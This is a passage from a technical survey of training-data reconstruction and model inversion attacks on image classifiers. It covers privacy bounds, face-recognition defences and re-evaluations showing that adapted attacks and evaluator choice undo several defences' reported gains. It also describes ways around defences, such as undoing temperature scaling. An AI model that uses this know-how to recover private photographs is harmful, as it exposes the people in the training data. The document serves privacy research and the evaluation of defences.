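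The result assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the data, but attackers usually know something. Knowing that pixel values must lie between −1 and 1 rules out the points (1, 3) and (1, −3) but still allows (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). If the attacker also knows that 0 is black, the lowest possible value, no split along the second pixel is possible. Refael and colleagues left out such knowledge to find out how much can be learned from the equation alone.

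They then tested what happens as prior knowledge gets weaker. In the first experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and ran the attack from starting points at various distances from the origin. Every run reached nearly the same value of the attack's objective, between 330 and 332. But the average distance from the five best reconstructions to the training set increased as the starting distance moved further from 1.

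The poor results are convincing because the five best reconstructions were chosen using the true training data, which favours the attack. The link to the theorem is weaker, because the theorem's false data sets bring the objective to zero and these runs stopped well above that. The experiment shows that an attacker could not have used the objective to tell good runs from bad ones, but it does not show that the bad runs had found other exact solutions.

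The second experiment used CIFAR-10 images and the three-layer design from the 2022 attack. Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the training data without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, which is what merging would produce.

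A secret shift is one suggested defence, but its proposers concede that an attacker might infer the range of the data from the model. The shift is a single number, so it may also be easy to find by trying different values and keeping whichever produces recognisable pictures. The 2022 attack takes about half an hour to produce 1,000 candidates, so trying 100 shifts would take about two days on one graphics processor.

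However, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Data Reconstruction* that reconstructions started from random images can look like valid training images even though they were never in the training set. They tested only networks with at most one hidden layer. A prior that makes every candidate look natural would make this problem worse.

Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training makes networks less vulnerable, because points can be split further as the weights approach an exact solution. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions, although training for a hundredth of the time made little difference. These findings can both be true, because Refael's theorem concerns which solutions exist, while Haim's attack started at the right scale and so tended to find the real training data.

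### When the solution is unique

Some networks determine their training data. *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a power instead of using ReLU. With a power of 1 or 2, the equation fixes only a summary of the data that many data sets share. With a power of 3 or more, the gradient curves with the input, so two points no longer contribute the same as their average. The equation then almost always determines every training point on the margin, provided the points are independent and have length 1, and the network is wide enough.

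For a power of 3 and inputs with d values, the width condition requires at least d(d + 1)/2 units. That is about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image, but Haim and colleagues' main networks had only 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The condition also fails if the margin points do not span the input space, because the first layer's weights are sums of those points. The uniqueness result therefore does not contradict the result for ReLU networks.

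In practice, attacks on weights keep improving. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the 2022 attack to networks with more than two classes. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions of 100 data points as the network gets wider. Shen and colleagues improved several existing attacks by splitting candidates during the search, which helps the search get past points where it stalls.

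### One target and one guess

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) avoided the selection problem by fixing the target in advance. The attacker knows the training procedure and every training record except one. The attacker trains thousands of similar models, each with a different image in place of the unknown record, then trains another network to reconstruct that image from a model's weights. This network produces one guess for each target, and the evaluator compares that guess with the target.

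A guess counts as a success if it is closer to the target than any image the attacker already had. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over 1,000 targets.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack using the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's raw class values | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack using the weights, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

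The third row is relevant to attackers who cannot see the weights. Balle and colleagues gave the attack only the model's raw outputs, before conversion into confidence scores, on 200 or 500 other images, and it still beat the nearest image. The attack failed when the attacker did not know the random initial weights. Few real attackers would know these or the rest of the training set, so the experiment measures what a model can reveal in a worst case.

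When the researchers trained the models with strong differential privacy, the attack produced realistic digits that were "wildly incorrect". An attacker with no access to the target would have no way to tell that they were wrong. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that differential privacy puts an upper limit on the probability that a possible record was in the training set, even if a reconstruction closely resembles it.

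### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues also defined a property of the training procedure that limits every possible attack, not only their own. Let Z be the unknown record, drawn from a prior that describes what the attacker already believes about it. Let R(θ) be the attack's guess after seeing the model θ, and let ℓ measure the error. The procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every choice of the other training records,

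$$\Pr[\ell(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta] \le \gamma$$

No attack can then come within η of the record with a probability above γ. If the baseline guess is a single answer $z_0$, it succeeds at best with probability

$$\kappa = \max_{z_0} \Pr[\ell(Z, z_0) \le \eta]$$

Balle and colleagues proved that training with ε-differential privacy gives $\gamma = \kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, so access to the model can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

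If an attacker must pick the missing photograph from ten equally likely candidates, the baseline κ is 10%. At ε = 1, no attack can succeed more than about 27% of the time. At ε = 4, the formula gives 546%, so it places no limit on the attack's success rate.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives a much tighter bound for the standard method of private training, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The paper also presents an attack to compare with the bound. The attacker sees all the noisy gradients, calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate that best aligns with them. The table shows the results for ten candidate MNIST images at ε = 4. The columns differ in how likely each training step was to use a given record.

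| | 1% of records per step | 99% of records per step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline guess | 10% | 10% |
| Best attack | about 15% | about 32% |
| Upper bound | about 20% | about 35% |

Because the attack comes close to the bound, a stronger attack could do only a few points better. Most evaluations in this field have no such bound. The two columns have the same ε but different risks, so ε alone does not determine how well a model resists reconstruction.

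The loss of accuracy can be moderate. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Hayes and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that had already learned from public images. Its accuracy was 93.9% without differential privacy, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived one bound for all three risks in the title:

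$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\kappa)$$

Here f(κ) is the lowest rate at which any test for whether a record was in the training data can miss real members while wrongly flagging non-members at rate κ. If the best test with a 10% false positive rate finds 35% of members, no attack with a 10% baseline can succeed more than 35% of the time.

This bound never exceeds 100%, but its usefulness depends on how precisely the evaluator knows f. If the evaluator knows only that ε is 4 and that δ, the small allowance for exceeding it, is 0.00001, the bound for ten candidates is about 98%. A full analysis of the training procedure gives a much lower figure. In one test with a language model, the more precise calculation allowed less noise at the same risk and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

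### Choosing the error and the prior

The bound holds for any measure of error, but someone must choose one. Balle and colleagues call this a policy question and suggest basing the measure on the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person. In a photograph of a car, that might be the number plate. If four digits are unknown, the baseline chance of guessing them is one in 10,000, and the simple formula limits the chance of success at ε = 4 to about 0.5%, however well the attack reconstructs the background.

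The threshold η matters as much. In the earlier example of ten photographs of one woman, a generic picture of her face was 1.0 away from each photograph. With η = 1.0, the baseline attacker can submit the generic picture and always succeed, so κ is 100% and the bound is useless. With η = 0.1, the attacker has to identify the right photograph, and κ falls to 10%. If the error is instead based on whether a classifier identifies the same person, the guarantee covers only reconstructions that the classifier labels as a match.

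*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on mean squared error without specifying a prior, but the bound applies only to attackers whose guesses are correct on average. Real attacks on images rarely meet that condition, as the paper acknowledges, because they favour smooth or natural-looking pictures.

The choice of prior can greatly change the reported risk. Kulynych and colleagues analysed state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. A standard calculation gives an attacker a worst-case gain of more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. An intermediate method gives 73 points, and their own gives 52. When the attacker is guessing whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their bound on the gain is below 0.001 points.

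That last figure has the same weakness as plain accuracy. Guessing that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so even a release that revealed every patient could add only 0.01 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues warn more generally that an organisation could make its release look safe by choosing a baseline that is too low, and they call for organisations to justify their choice openly.

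The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each photograph is a record and a person has 20 of them, removing that person can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{20\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1, this factor is about 485 million, so this simple bound guarantees almost no protection against an attack on the person's general appearance. To cover that risk, the training procedure must treat all of a person's photographs as one record.

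## Defences tested again with stronger attacks and a second evaluator

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, but most defences designed specifically against model inversion have no such bound. Their designers test them by attacking a defended and an undefended model and comparing the results, so the evidence depends on the attack and the evaluator used. When other researchers changed either one, several defences protected much less than their designers had reported.

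### The defences and how researchers report their gains

The same defences recur in most comparisons:

- **MID** and **BiDO**, which appeared earlier, reduce how much the model's outputs or internal features depend on the input.
- **TL-DMI** starts from a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs.
- **Negative label smoothing**, which also appeared earlier, changes the training targets so that the model becomes overconfident.
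- **RoLSS** removes the skip connections (shortcuts that carry signals past a layer) from the network's last stage. A variant called SSF only weakens them, and another, TTS, removes them partway through training.
- **Trap-MID** teaches the model to assign any image with a hidden trigger pattern to a particular person, so that an attack may reconstruct the trigger instead of the face.
- **MIDRE** erases random parts of the training photographs.

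Papers usually report how far a defence lowers attack accuracy under one fixed attack, and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary test photographs. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, the paper that introduced TL-DMI, combine the two in a ratio:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{fall in attack accuracy}}{\text{fall in test accuracy}}$$

On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy from 88.46% to 22.36% and test accuracy from 94.22% to 91.12%. The drop in attack accuracy divided by the drop in test accuracy (Δ) is 66.10/3.10, or about 21, compared with about 4 for BiDO.

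The ratio favours defences that do little against the attack but barely lower test accuracy. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, report a Δ of 31.5 for TTS on a ResNet-34 and 5.7 for RoLSS. TTS lowered attack accuracy by only 9 points, to 82%, while RoLSS lowered it by 19, but TTS scores higher because it lowered test accuracy by only 0.29 points. When test accuracy barely changes, the ratio means very little. In one of the TL-DMI tests, attack accuracy fell from 84% to 50% and test accuracy fell by 0.04 points, which would make Δ 850. In another, on dog breeds, the defended model was more accurate than the undefended one, so Δ would be negative even though attack accuracy fell by 31 points.

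Defences also need a baseline, because a less accurate model is often harder to attack. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, stopped the training of an undefended ResNet-152 early. This lowered its test accuracy from 95.8% to 91.7% and attack accuracy from 88.1% to 63.4%. Δ, the drop in attack accuracy divided by the drop in test accuracy, was therefore 6.0. In the same study, Δ was 3.4 for BiDO and 5.7 for RoLSS, so by this measure both did worse than stopping early.

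The 2024 papers on TL-DMI and RoLSS account for differences in test accuracy by attacking models at several points during training and comparing those with equal accuracy. TL-DMI still does well in that comparison. At a test accuracy of about 91%, it cut attack accuracy on ResNet-18 from 92% to 22%.

How much accuracy a model loses to a defence also depends on the defence's settings. Zhang and colleagues found that TL-DMI reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA by more than 16%. For the same defence, data and architecture, Smith and colleagues report a loss of about 3 points, from 84.5% to 81.4%. Studies can differ in how many layers they train on private photographs, and a paper that reports only one setting shows only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and protection.

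The choice of attack can matter more than any of this. In *Trap-MID* (2024), Liu and Chen report results for several attacks on the same defended model. For one version of the defence, attack accuracy was 0.04% with the generator attack from *The Secret Revealer* and 89% with the strongest attack, so either figure alone would mislead.

Early results also suggested that the published gains might not hold on other models. Qiu and colleagues ran Plug & Play on a ResNet-152 that recognised 98.5% of test photographs. Attack accuracy was 97% without a defence and between 95% and 100% with MID, BiDO, TL-DMI or negative label smoothing. Only TTS clearly lowered it, to 86%. They conclude that current defences cannot reduce the leak without making the model less accurate. But the defence settings they used lowered test accuracy by at most 3 points, so stronger settings might have protected more.

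### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most defence papers run Plug & Play with its published settings, whatever defence the model uses. If a defence happens to disrupt the attack at those settings, the model will look private even though a slightly different attack would succeed. Researchers who study adversarial examples had already seen defences repeatedly look strong until someone adapted the attack to them.

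In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer published the broadest test of this kind for model inversion. They compared 13 kinds of target model:

- an undefended model
- the seven defences listed above, plus the SSF variant of RoLSS
- Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of photographs
- two strengths of adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to mislead it
- AT-AT, which Torp and colleagues designed as an experimental tool and not as a practical defence.

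They trained or obtained each kind in two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, for two face datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA, making 52 models in total. The attacks targeted 100 people in each model. Besides the standard Plug & Play attack, they ran two adapted versions with a changed objective and a larger step size. The generator and the target models stayed the same.

The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. "Strongest attack" is the highest of the three scores. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how many points lower attack accuracy was on each defended model than on the undefended one under the same kind of attack.

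| Target model | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Gain, standard | Gain, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | | |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 | 27.7 |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 | 9.6 |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 36.7 | 26.5 |
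| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 6.9 | 9.3 |

Negative label smoothing, which Struppek and colleagues had presented as better than the best existing defences, lost more than half of its gain. Trap-MID lost about three quarters of its gain. RoLSS kept almost all of its gain but lowered test accuracy by 5.7 points.

Smith and colleagues point out that Trap-MID leaks more under the strongest attack (87.3% attack accuracy) than the undefended model does under the standard one (82.3%). But the same strong attack reaches 96.9% on the undefended model, so Trap-MID still lowers its accuracy by 9.6 points.

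Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from differences between training runs. With the standard attack, the undefended ResNet-152 scored 82.3% in this study, 86.8% in the study by Ho and colleagues and 88.2% in the earlier one by Torp and colleagues. BiDO's gain of 7 to 9 points is only slightly larger than the 5.9-point range of these scores.

On the CelebA models with the same architecture, the picture was different:

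- Negative label smoothing held up well. Attack accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while for the undefended model it rose from 45.9% to 69.5%.
- MID did worse than no defence. Its attack accuracy reached 78.1%, and its test accuracy was about 4 points lower than the undefended model's.
- RoLSS kept attack accuracy at 7.2%, but the model recognised only 53.7% of test photographs.

A gain measured on one collection of faces may therefore disappear on another. Across both collections, an adapted attack beat the standard one on 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 models. The exception was AT-AT on FaceScrub, where attack accuracy stayed at 5.8%.

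Taking the highest of three scores somewhat favours the attacker, because a real attacker has no evaluation classifier to show which version worked best. It made little difference here, since a single adapted version was the strongest against every model in the table except MID, where it reached 56.3%, compared with 59.0% for the best version.

Some designers had tried to adapt attacks to their own defences. Struppek and colleagues tested changes to the objective and the step size only separately, so they missed the weakness in negative label smoothing. Liu and Chen considered attackers who know about Trap-MID's triggers. MIDRE's designers considered attackers who know which parts of the images it erases, and found that this knowledge did not help.

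The table may not include the strongest possible attack. Smith and colleagues also tested IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's internal features. The same changes to its objective and step size made it weaker against most models, but raised its attack accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2%. Unmodified IF-GMI reached 77.4% on MIDRE and 93.5% on BiDO, higher than any version of Plug & Play. An attack that works well against one defence can work poorly against another, so evaluators need to try several.

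### The same pictures scored by two classifiers

The scores so far come from the standard evaluator, an Inception-v3 classifier trained on the private photographs. Smith and colleagues trained a second Inception-v3 on the same people, using adversarial training. Small changes to an image are less likely to mislead this robust evaluator, so it has to rely more on features that people can see. On real FaceScrub test photographs, the standard evaluator was right 96.9% of the time and the robust one 93.3%.

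The table gives both evaluators' scores for the same pictures from the standard attack on ResNet-152. It also gives the robust evaluator's score for the strongest attack, and the FaceNet distance between the standard attack's pictures and the nearest private photograph.

| Target model | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | Robust evaluator, strongest attack | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
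| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% | 65.7% | 0.83 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 47.0% | 58.1% | 0.86 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 1.09 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% | 47.6% | 1.22 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 96.0% | 0.85 |

The undefended model leaks more than the one with stronger adversarial training under the standard evaluator (82.3% against 43.0%), but less under the robust evaluator (46.3% against 90.1%). The choice of evaluator therefore determines which model appears more private, even though the pictures are the same for both evaluators.

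The gain from RoLSS also depends on the evaluator. Under the standard attack, RoLSS lowers attack accuracy by 35 points when measured with the standard evaluator, but not at all when measured with the robust one. Under the strongest attack, RoLSS lowers attack accuracy by 18 points when measured with the robust evaluator.

Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. An ordinary classifier may accept a picture because of patterns people cannot see, and may miss a visible likeness. The robust evaluator is less accurate on real photographs and has its own blind spots. The researchers therefore use the gap between the two scores only to indicate how much the result depends on the choice of evaluator.

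Similar training may explain part of the gap. The robust evaluator and the FaceScrub model with stronger adversarial training both learned from images altered by up to the same amount, so they may have learned similar features. An image made to score well on one would then tend to score well on the other, as happens with an ordinary target model and an ordinary evaluator.

FaceNet offers a more independent check because it was trained on a separate collection of faces. Its distances are nearly the same for pictures from the model with stronger adversarial training (0.85), the undefended model (0.81) and BiDO (0.83). This suggests that the standard evaluator understates the leak from the adversarially trained model, since it accepts only 43% of that model's pictures but 75% of BiDO's. But the distances do not support the idea that adversarial training doubles the leak. Smith and colleagues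 did not ask people to judge the pictures, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

On CelebA, the undefended ResNet-152 scored 45.9% with the standard evaluator and 51.8% with the robust one, so the large drop on FaceScrub is not a general property of undefended models. Scores for adversarially trained models rose on both collections under the robust evaluator. On CelebA, the stronger version went from 26.6% to 73.4%.

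### Defences scored by a multimodal judge

Ho and colleagues also applied their multimodal judge, which compares each reconstruction with four real photographs of the victim, to four defended models. All four are versions of a ResNet-101 trained on FaceScrub, and the attack was the standard Plug & Play. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the relative drop in success rate under each defence.

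| Target model | Test accuracy | Success by classifier | Success by judge | Cut, by classifier | Cut, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.86% | 84.69% | 28.68% | | |
| TL-DMI | 92.51% | 34.17% | 25.09% | 60% | 13% |
| RoLSS | 92.98% | 43.47% | 19.46% | 49% | 32% |
| TTS | 94.16% | 42.52% | 18.44% | 50% | 36% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 16.56% | 10.54% | 80% | 63% |

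TL-DMI ranks above RoLSS and TTS when measured by the classifier, but below both when measured by the judge. Several of the researchers behind this test also designed all three defences, so the new result is unfavourable to one of their own. Negative label smoothing ranks first with both evaluators, but this test did not include the adapted attacks that weakened it on FaceScrub.

Of the pictures that the judge accepted, the classifier also accepted 90% for the undefended model but only 43% for TL-DMI. Some of the fall from 84.69% to 34.17% may therefore come from the classifier failing to recognise likenesses that the judge accepted.

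The judge's errors make the 13% figure uncertain. If it wrongly accepted 22.88% of failures for both models, as it did on the human-labelled pictures, the correction formula given earlier would put the true success rate at about 8% without a defence and 3% with TL-DMI, a cut of about 62%. With the lower error rate from the other set of human labels (15.13%), the cut would be about 26%. So 13% is a low estimate if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

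However, the error rates probably differ between defences, as they did between attacks. The judge accepted only 19.46% of all the RoLSS pictures, so it cannot have wrongly accepted 22.88% of the failures among them. For negative label smoothing, the rate of wrong acceptances is at most about 10.5%. Such differences could also explain why RoLSS overtakes TL-DMI, since the two defences are less than 6 points apart.

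Smith and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-152 favour TL-DMI over RoLSS. Under both of their evaluators, far fewer reconstructions from the TL-DMI model count as successful, and their FaceNet distance from the real photographs is larger (1.09 against 0.86). With the strongest attack, the distances are 0.95 and 0.83. Ho and colleagues used a different architecture, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but human viewers need to confirm the judge's ranking before anyone relies on it.

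To distinguish success rates of 25% and 19% reliably, an evaluator would need human verdicts on roughly 850 pictures from each defended model. With three workers judging each picture at the 2015 rate of 8 cents per verdict, this would cost about $200 per defence.

### What a fair report of a gain would contain

A fair report would compare the defended and undefended models under several attacks and evaluators, rather than reduce the results to a single ratio. For negative label smoothing on the FaceScrub ResNet-152, it could say that the defence lowers test accuracy by 3.2 points and cuts the standard attack's accuracy from 82.3% to 10.5%. Against the strongest attack, the defence lowers attack accuracy from 96.9% to 69.2% by the standard evaluator and from 76.4% to 47.6% by the robust one, and the FaceNet distance to the nearest real photograph rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The defence makes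 the attack harder but leaves many people exposed, which readers would miss if they saw only the standard attack's results.

The undefended model should have about the same test accuracy as the defended one, so that the defence isn't credited with protection that stopping training early would also provide. Training each model several times would show which gains are larger than chance would produce. If a judge's errors could change the ranking, the evaluator should measure them separately for each defence. The designers should fix the defence's settings before running the final attacks. Otherwise they may choose the settings that happen to resist those attacks best.

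Both re-evaluations used attacks with full access to the target model's weights, so they do not show how well the seven defences work against someone who sees only confidence scores. Other defences change the answers a model returns. These have to be tested against attackers who see only the answers, because anyone with the weights can bypass them. Qiu and colleagues found one such defence, SSD, especially effective against score-based and label-only attacks.

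Recent work on these defences still follows the older convention. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a defence that smooths a face classifier's answers and cuts the success rate of Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack to 4%. It was tested with the attack's recommended settings and a single FaceNet classifier as the evaluator.

It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond faces. Smith and colleagues tested only photographs of celebrities, and both of their architectures are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. TL-DMI's designers tested it on dog breeds, where it lowered attack accuracy from 91.9% to 60.9%, but they used the standard attack and one evaluation classifier.

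## Why defended models score well: removed information or a misled attack

A defence can lower attack accuracy by reducing the information the trained model holds about what people look like. It can also mislead the attack while leaving that information in the model, where a better attack may find it. Negative label smoothing seems to work at least partly by misleading the attack, since it resisted the standard attack much better than the adapted attacks by Smith and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 investigated why scores are low. *Confidently Wrong* examines the confidence scores that guide the attack, and Torp and colleagues examine what the models have learned.

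### High confidence about strangers

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues gave face classifiers photographs of people outside the training data, recorded the highest confidence score for each photograph, and averaged these scores. These people belong to none of the classes, so a reliable model should not be confident in any class. The table shows the averages for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, along with attack accuracy under the standard Plug & Play attack. BiDO+ is a version of BiDO that also trains on outside faces to reduce overconfidence on them.

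| Target model | Average confidence about strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| BiDO+ | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| TL-DMI | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Trap-MID | 0.35 | 70.4% |

BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing work on different principles, but all three make the model more confident about strangers. The researchers trained eight versions of each, with different settings and similar test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers resisted the attack better, with a correlation between confidence and attack accuracy of −0.96 for BiDO, −0.94 for MIDRE and −0.91 for negative label smoothing.

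The attack starts from randomly generated faces, which show nobody in the private data. Suppose a model confidently assigns every stranger to one of 530 people. Among 5,300 random faces, an average of ten will then get a high score for each person. The attack's first stage picks out those faces, so the search starts with scores close to the ones it is trying to reach.

Zhang and colleagues mapped each model's score for the target person over a two-dimensional slice of the generator's latent space, using the same generated faces for every model. On the undefended model, high scores occurred only in a small region around the target. On the defended models, high scores covered broad regions that included other people's faces, and the search ended in one of these regions. The gradient shrank once the score was near its maximum and gave the attack little guidance, an effect the researchers call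 premature saturation.

Overconfidence explains less of the defences' success than the correlations suggest. Changing a defence's settings can alter many properties of a model at once, so confidence may rise alongside whatever stops the attack. BiDO has the strongest correlation, but when BiDO+ cut confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, attack accuracy rose by only 3 points. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain little of BiDO's 37-point gain. TL-DMI also resists the attack well, even though its confidence is close to the undefended model's.

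Overconfidence also makes a model worse at rejecting strangers. A system that checks faces against a watchlist has to reject them, usually by requiring a minimum confidence score. If the minimum is set so that the system accepts 95% of photographs of known people, the undefended model also accepts 19% of strangers, and the model with negative label smoothing accepts 98%.

The second figure exaggerates the damage. With negative label smoothing, a random photograph of a known person still scores higher than one of a random stranger 93.7% of the time, about the same as without a defence (93.4%). Together, the two figures imply that a higher minimum score could accept at least 88% of known people and at most 20% of strangers. The model still distinguishes most strangers from known people, but only by small differences between scores very close to 1.

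### Changing the scores without changing what the model knows

To test whether confidence itself affects the attack, Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides every raw value $z_i$ by a constant T before converting the values into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 softens the scores and one below 1 sharpens them. Here are the scores for three people with raw values of 4, 2 and 1:

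| Temperature | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 |

Person A has the highest score at every temperature, so the predicted label and the test accuracy stay the same. But sharpening the scores can stall a search that uses the ordinary identity loss. The gradient of that loss for person A is $(p_A - 1)/T$, which is −0.156 at a temperature of 1 and −0.0014 at 0.25, more than 100 times smaller.

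Raising the temperature of a defended model from 4 to 35 lowered its average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24%.) Sharpening an undefended model's scores had the opposite effect, raising its confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowering attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's weights, so the model holds the same information about the training photographs as before. An attacker with the weights can remove the scaling or choose another temperature. Even an attacker who sees only the scores can undo it by raising each score to the power T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which turns the top row of the example back into the middle one. This method fails only if the service rounds the scores, because to three decimal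 places the top row becomes 1, 0 and 0.

A drop from 90% to 56% is therefore no evidence of how much the model has stored. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same effect with adversarial examples, where an extreme temperature can disrupt the attacker's search even though the model was trained in the standard way.

The experiment is weaker evidence for premature saturation in particular. Plug & Play chooses its starting faces and its final pictures by confidence score, but the search in between uses normalised raw values. If normalising means dividing the values by their total size, T cancels out and the search is the same at every temperature. The whole effect would then come from the two selection steps, where a poor candidate is hard to tell from a good one when all the scores are close to 1.

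Something besides overconfidence also hinders the attack. At a temperature of 35, the defended model was slightly less confident about strangers than the undefended one, but attack accuracy was still 6 points lower. Trying several temperatures would add little work to any white-box test of a defence, since it requires no retraining.

### Three tests of the information theory

MID and BiDO rest on the theory that a model leaks training data because its internal features depend too closely on its inputs. BiDO measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

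$$\text{HSIC}(X,Z) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top \right\|^2$$

X is the input image, Z is the list of features at some stage of the network, and φ and ψ turn X and Z, respectively, into longer lists of nonlinear functions. If X and Z are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, and HSIC is zero.

Torp and colleagues measured HSIC after each of the four main stages of ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub:

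| Target model | Attack accuracy | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.0% | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 72.1 | 72.3 | 29.7 | 61.9 |
| BiDO with changed settings | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

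The two most effective defences in the table left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO slightly raised HSIC, which it is meant to lower. On the smaller ResNet-18, it raised HSIC at the third stage from 37.8 to 73.8, while attack accuracy fell from 90% to 53%. The researchers then removed BiDO's reward for features that depend on the labels and weakened its penalty for features that depend on the inputs. HSIC fell sharply at the first three stages, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

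These results are stronger evidence against HSIC as a measure of leakage than against the theory. Each stage of the network computes its features from those of the stage before, so information missing at stage 1 cannot reappear at stage 4. In the last row of the table, HSIC is 2.2 at stage 1 and 71.8 at stage 4. The features at stage 1 must therefore carry far more information about the image than their low HSIC suggests.

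In another test, Torp and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training photographs. The labels then had nothing to do with the faces, so a network could fit them only by memorising each photograph. Their ResNet-152 learned 99.6% of the shuffled labels but classified only 0.1% of test photographs correctly.

Attack accuracy has no meaning for this model because, after shuffling, each label covers photographs of many different people, so the evaluation classifier has no intended person to recognise. The researchers instead measured the FaceNet distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph with the same label. This distance was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on the correct labels, which means the attack recovered very little.

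The attack looks for a face that represents a class, and these classes had no common face. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't make this kind of attack succeed, but other attacks may still exploit it. The network gives the assigned label for almost every photograph it trained on and almost never for other photographs, so anyone who knows a photograph's label could tell with near certainty whether it was in the training set.

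In the last test, Torp and colleagues did the opposite and deleted the same 97.8% of pixels from every training photograph. They chose which pixels to keep by training a separate network on complete photographs, with a penalty that pushed the weights of less useful pixels to zero. The table compares the model trained on the remaining pixels with their early-stopped undefended model, which had similar test accuracy.

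| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Plug & Play | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete photographs, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

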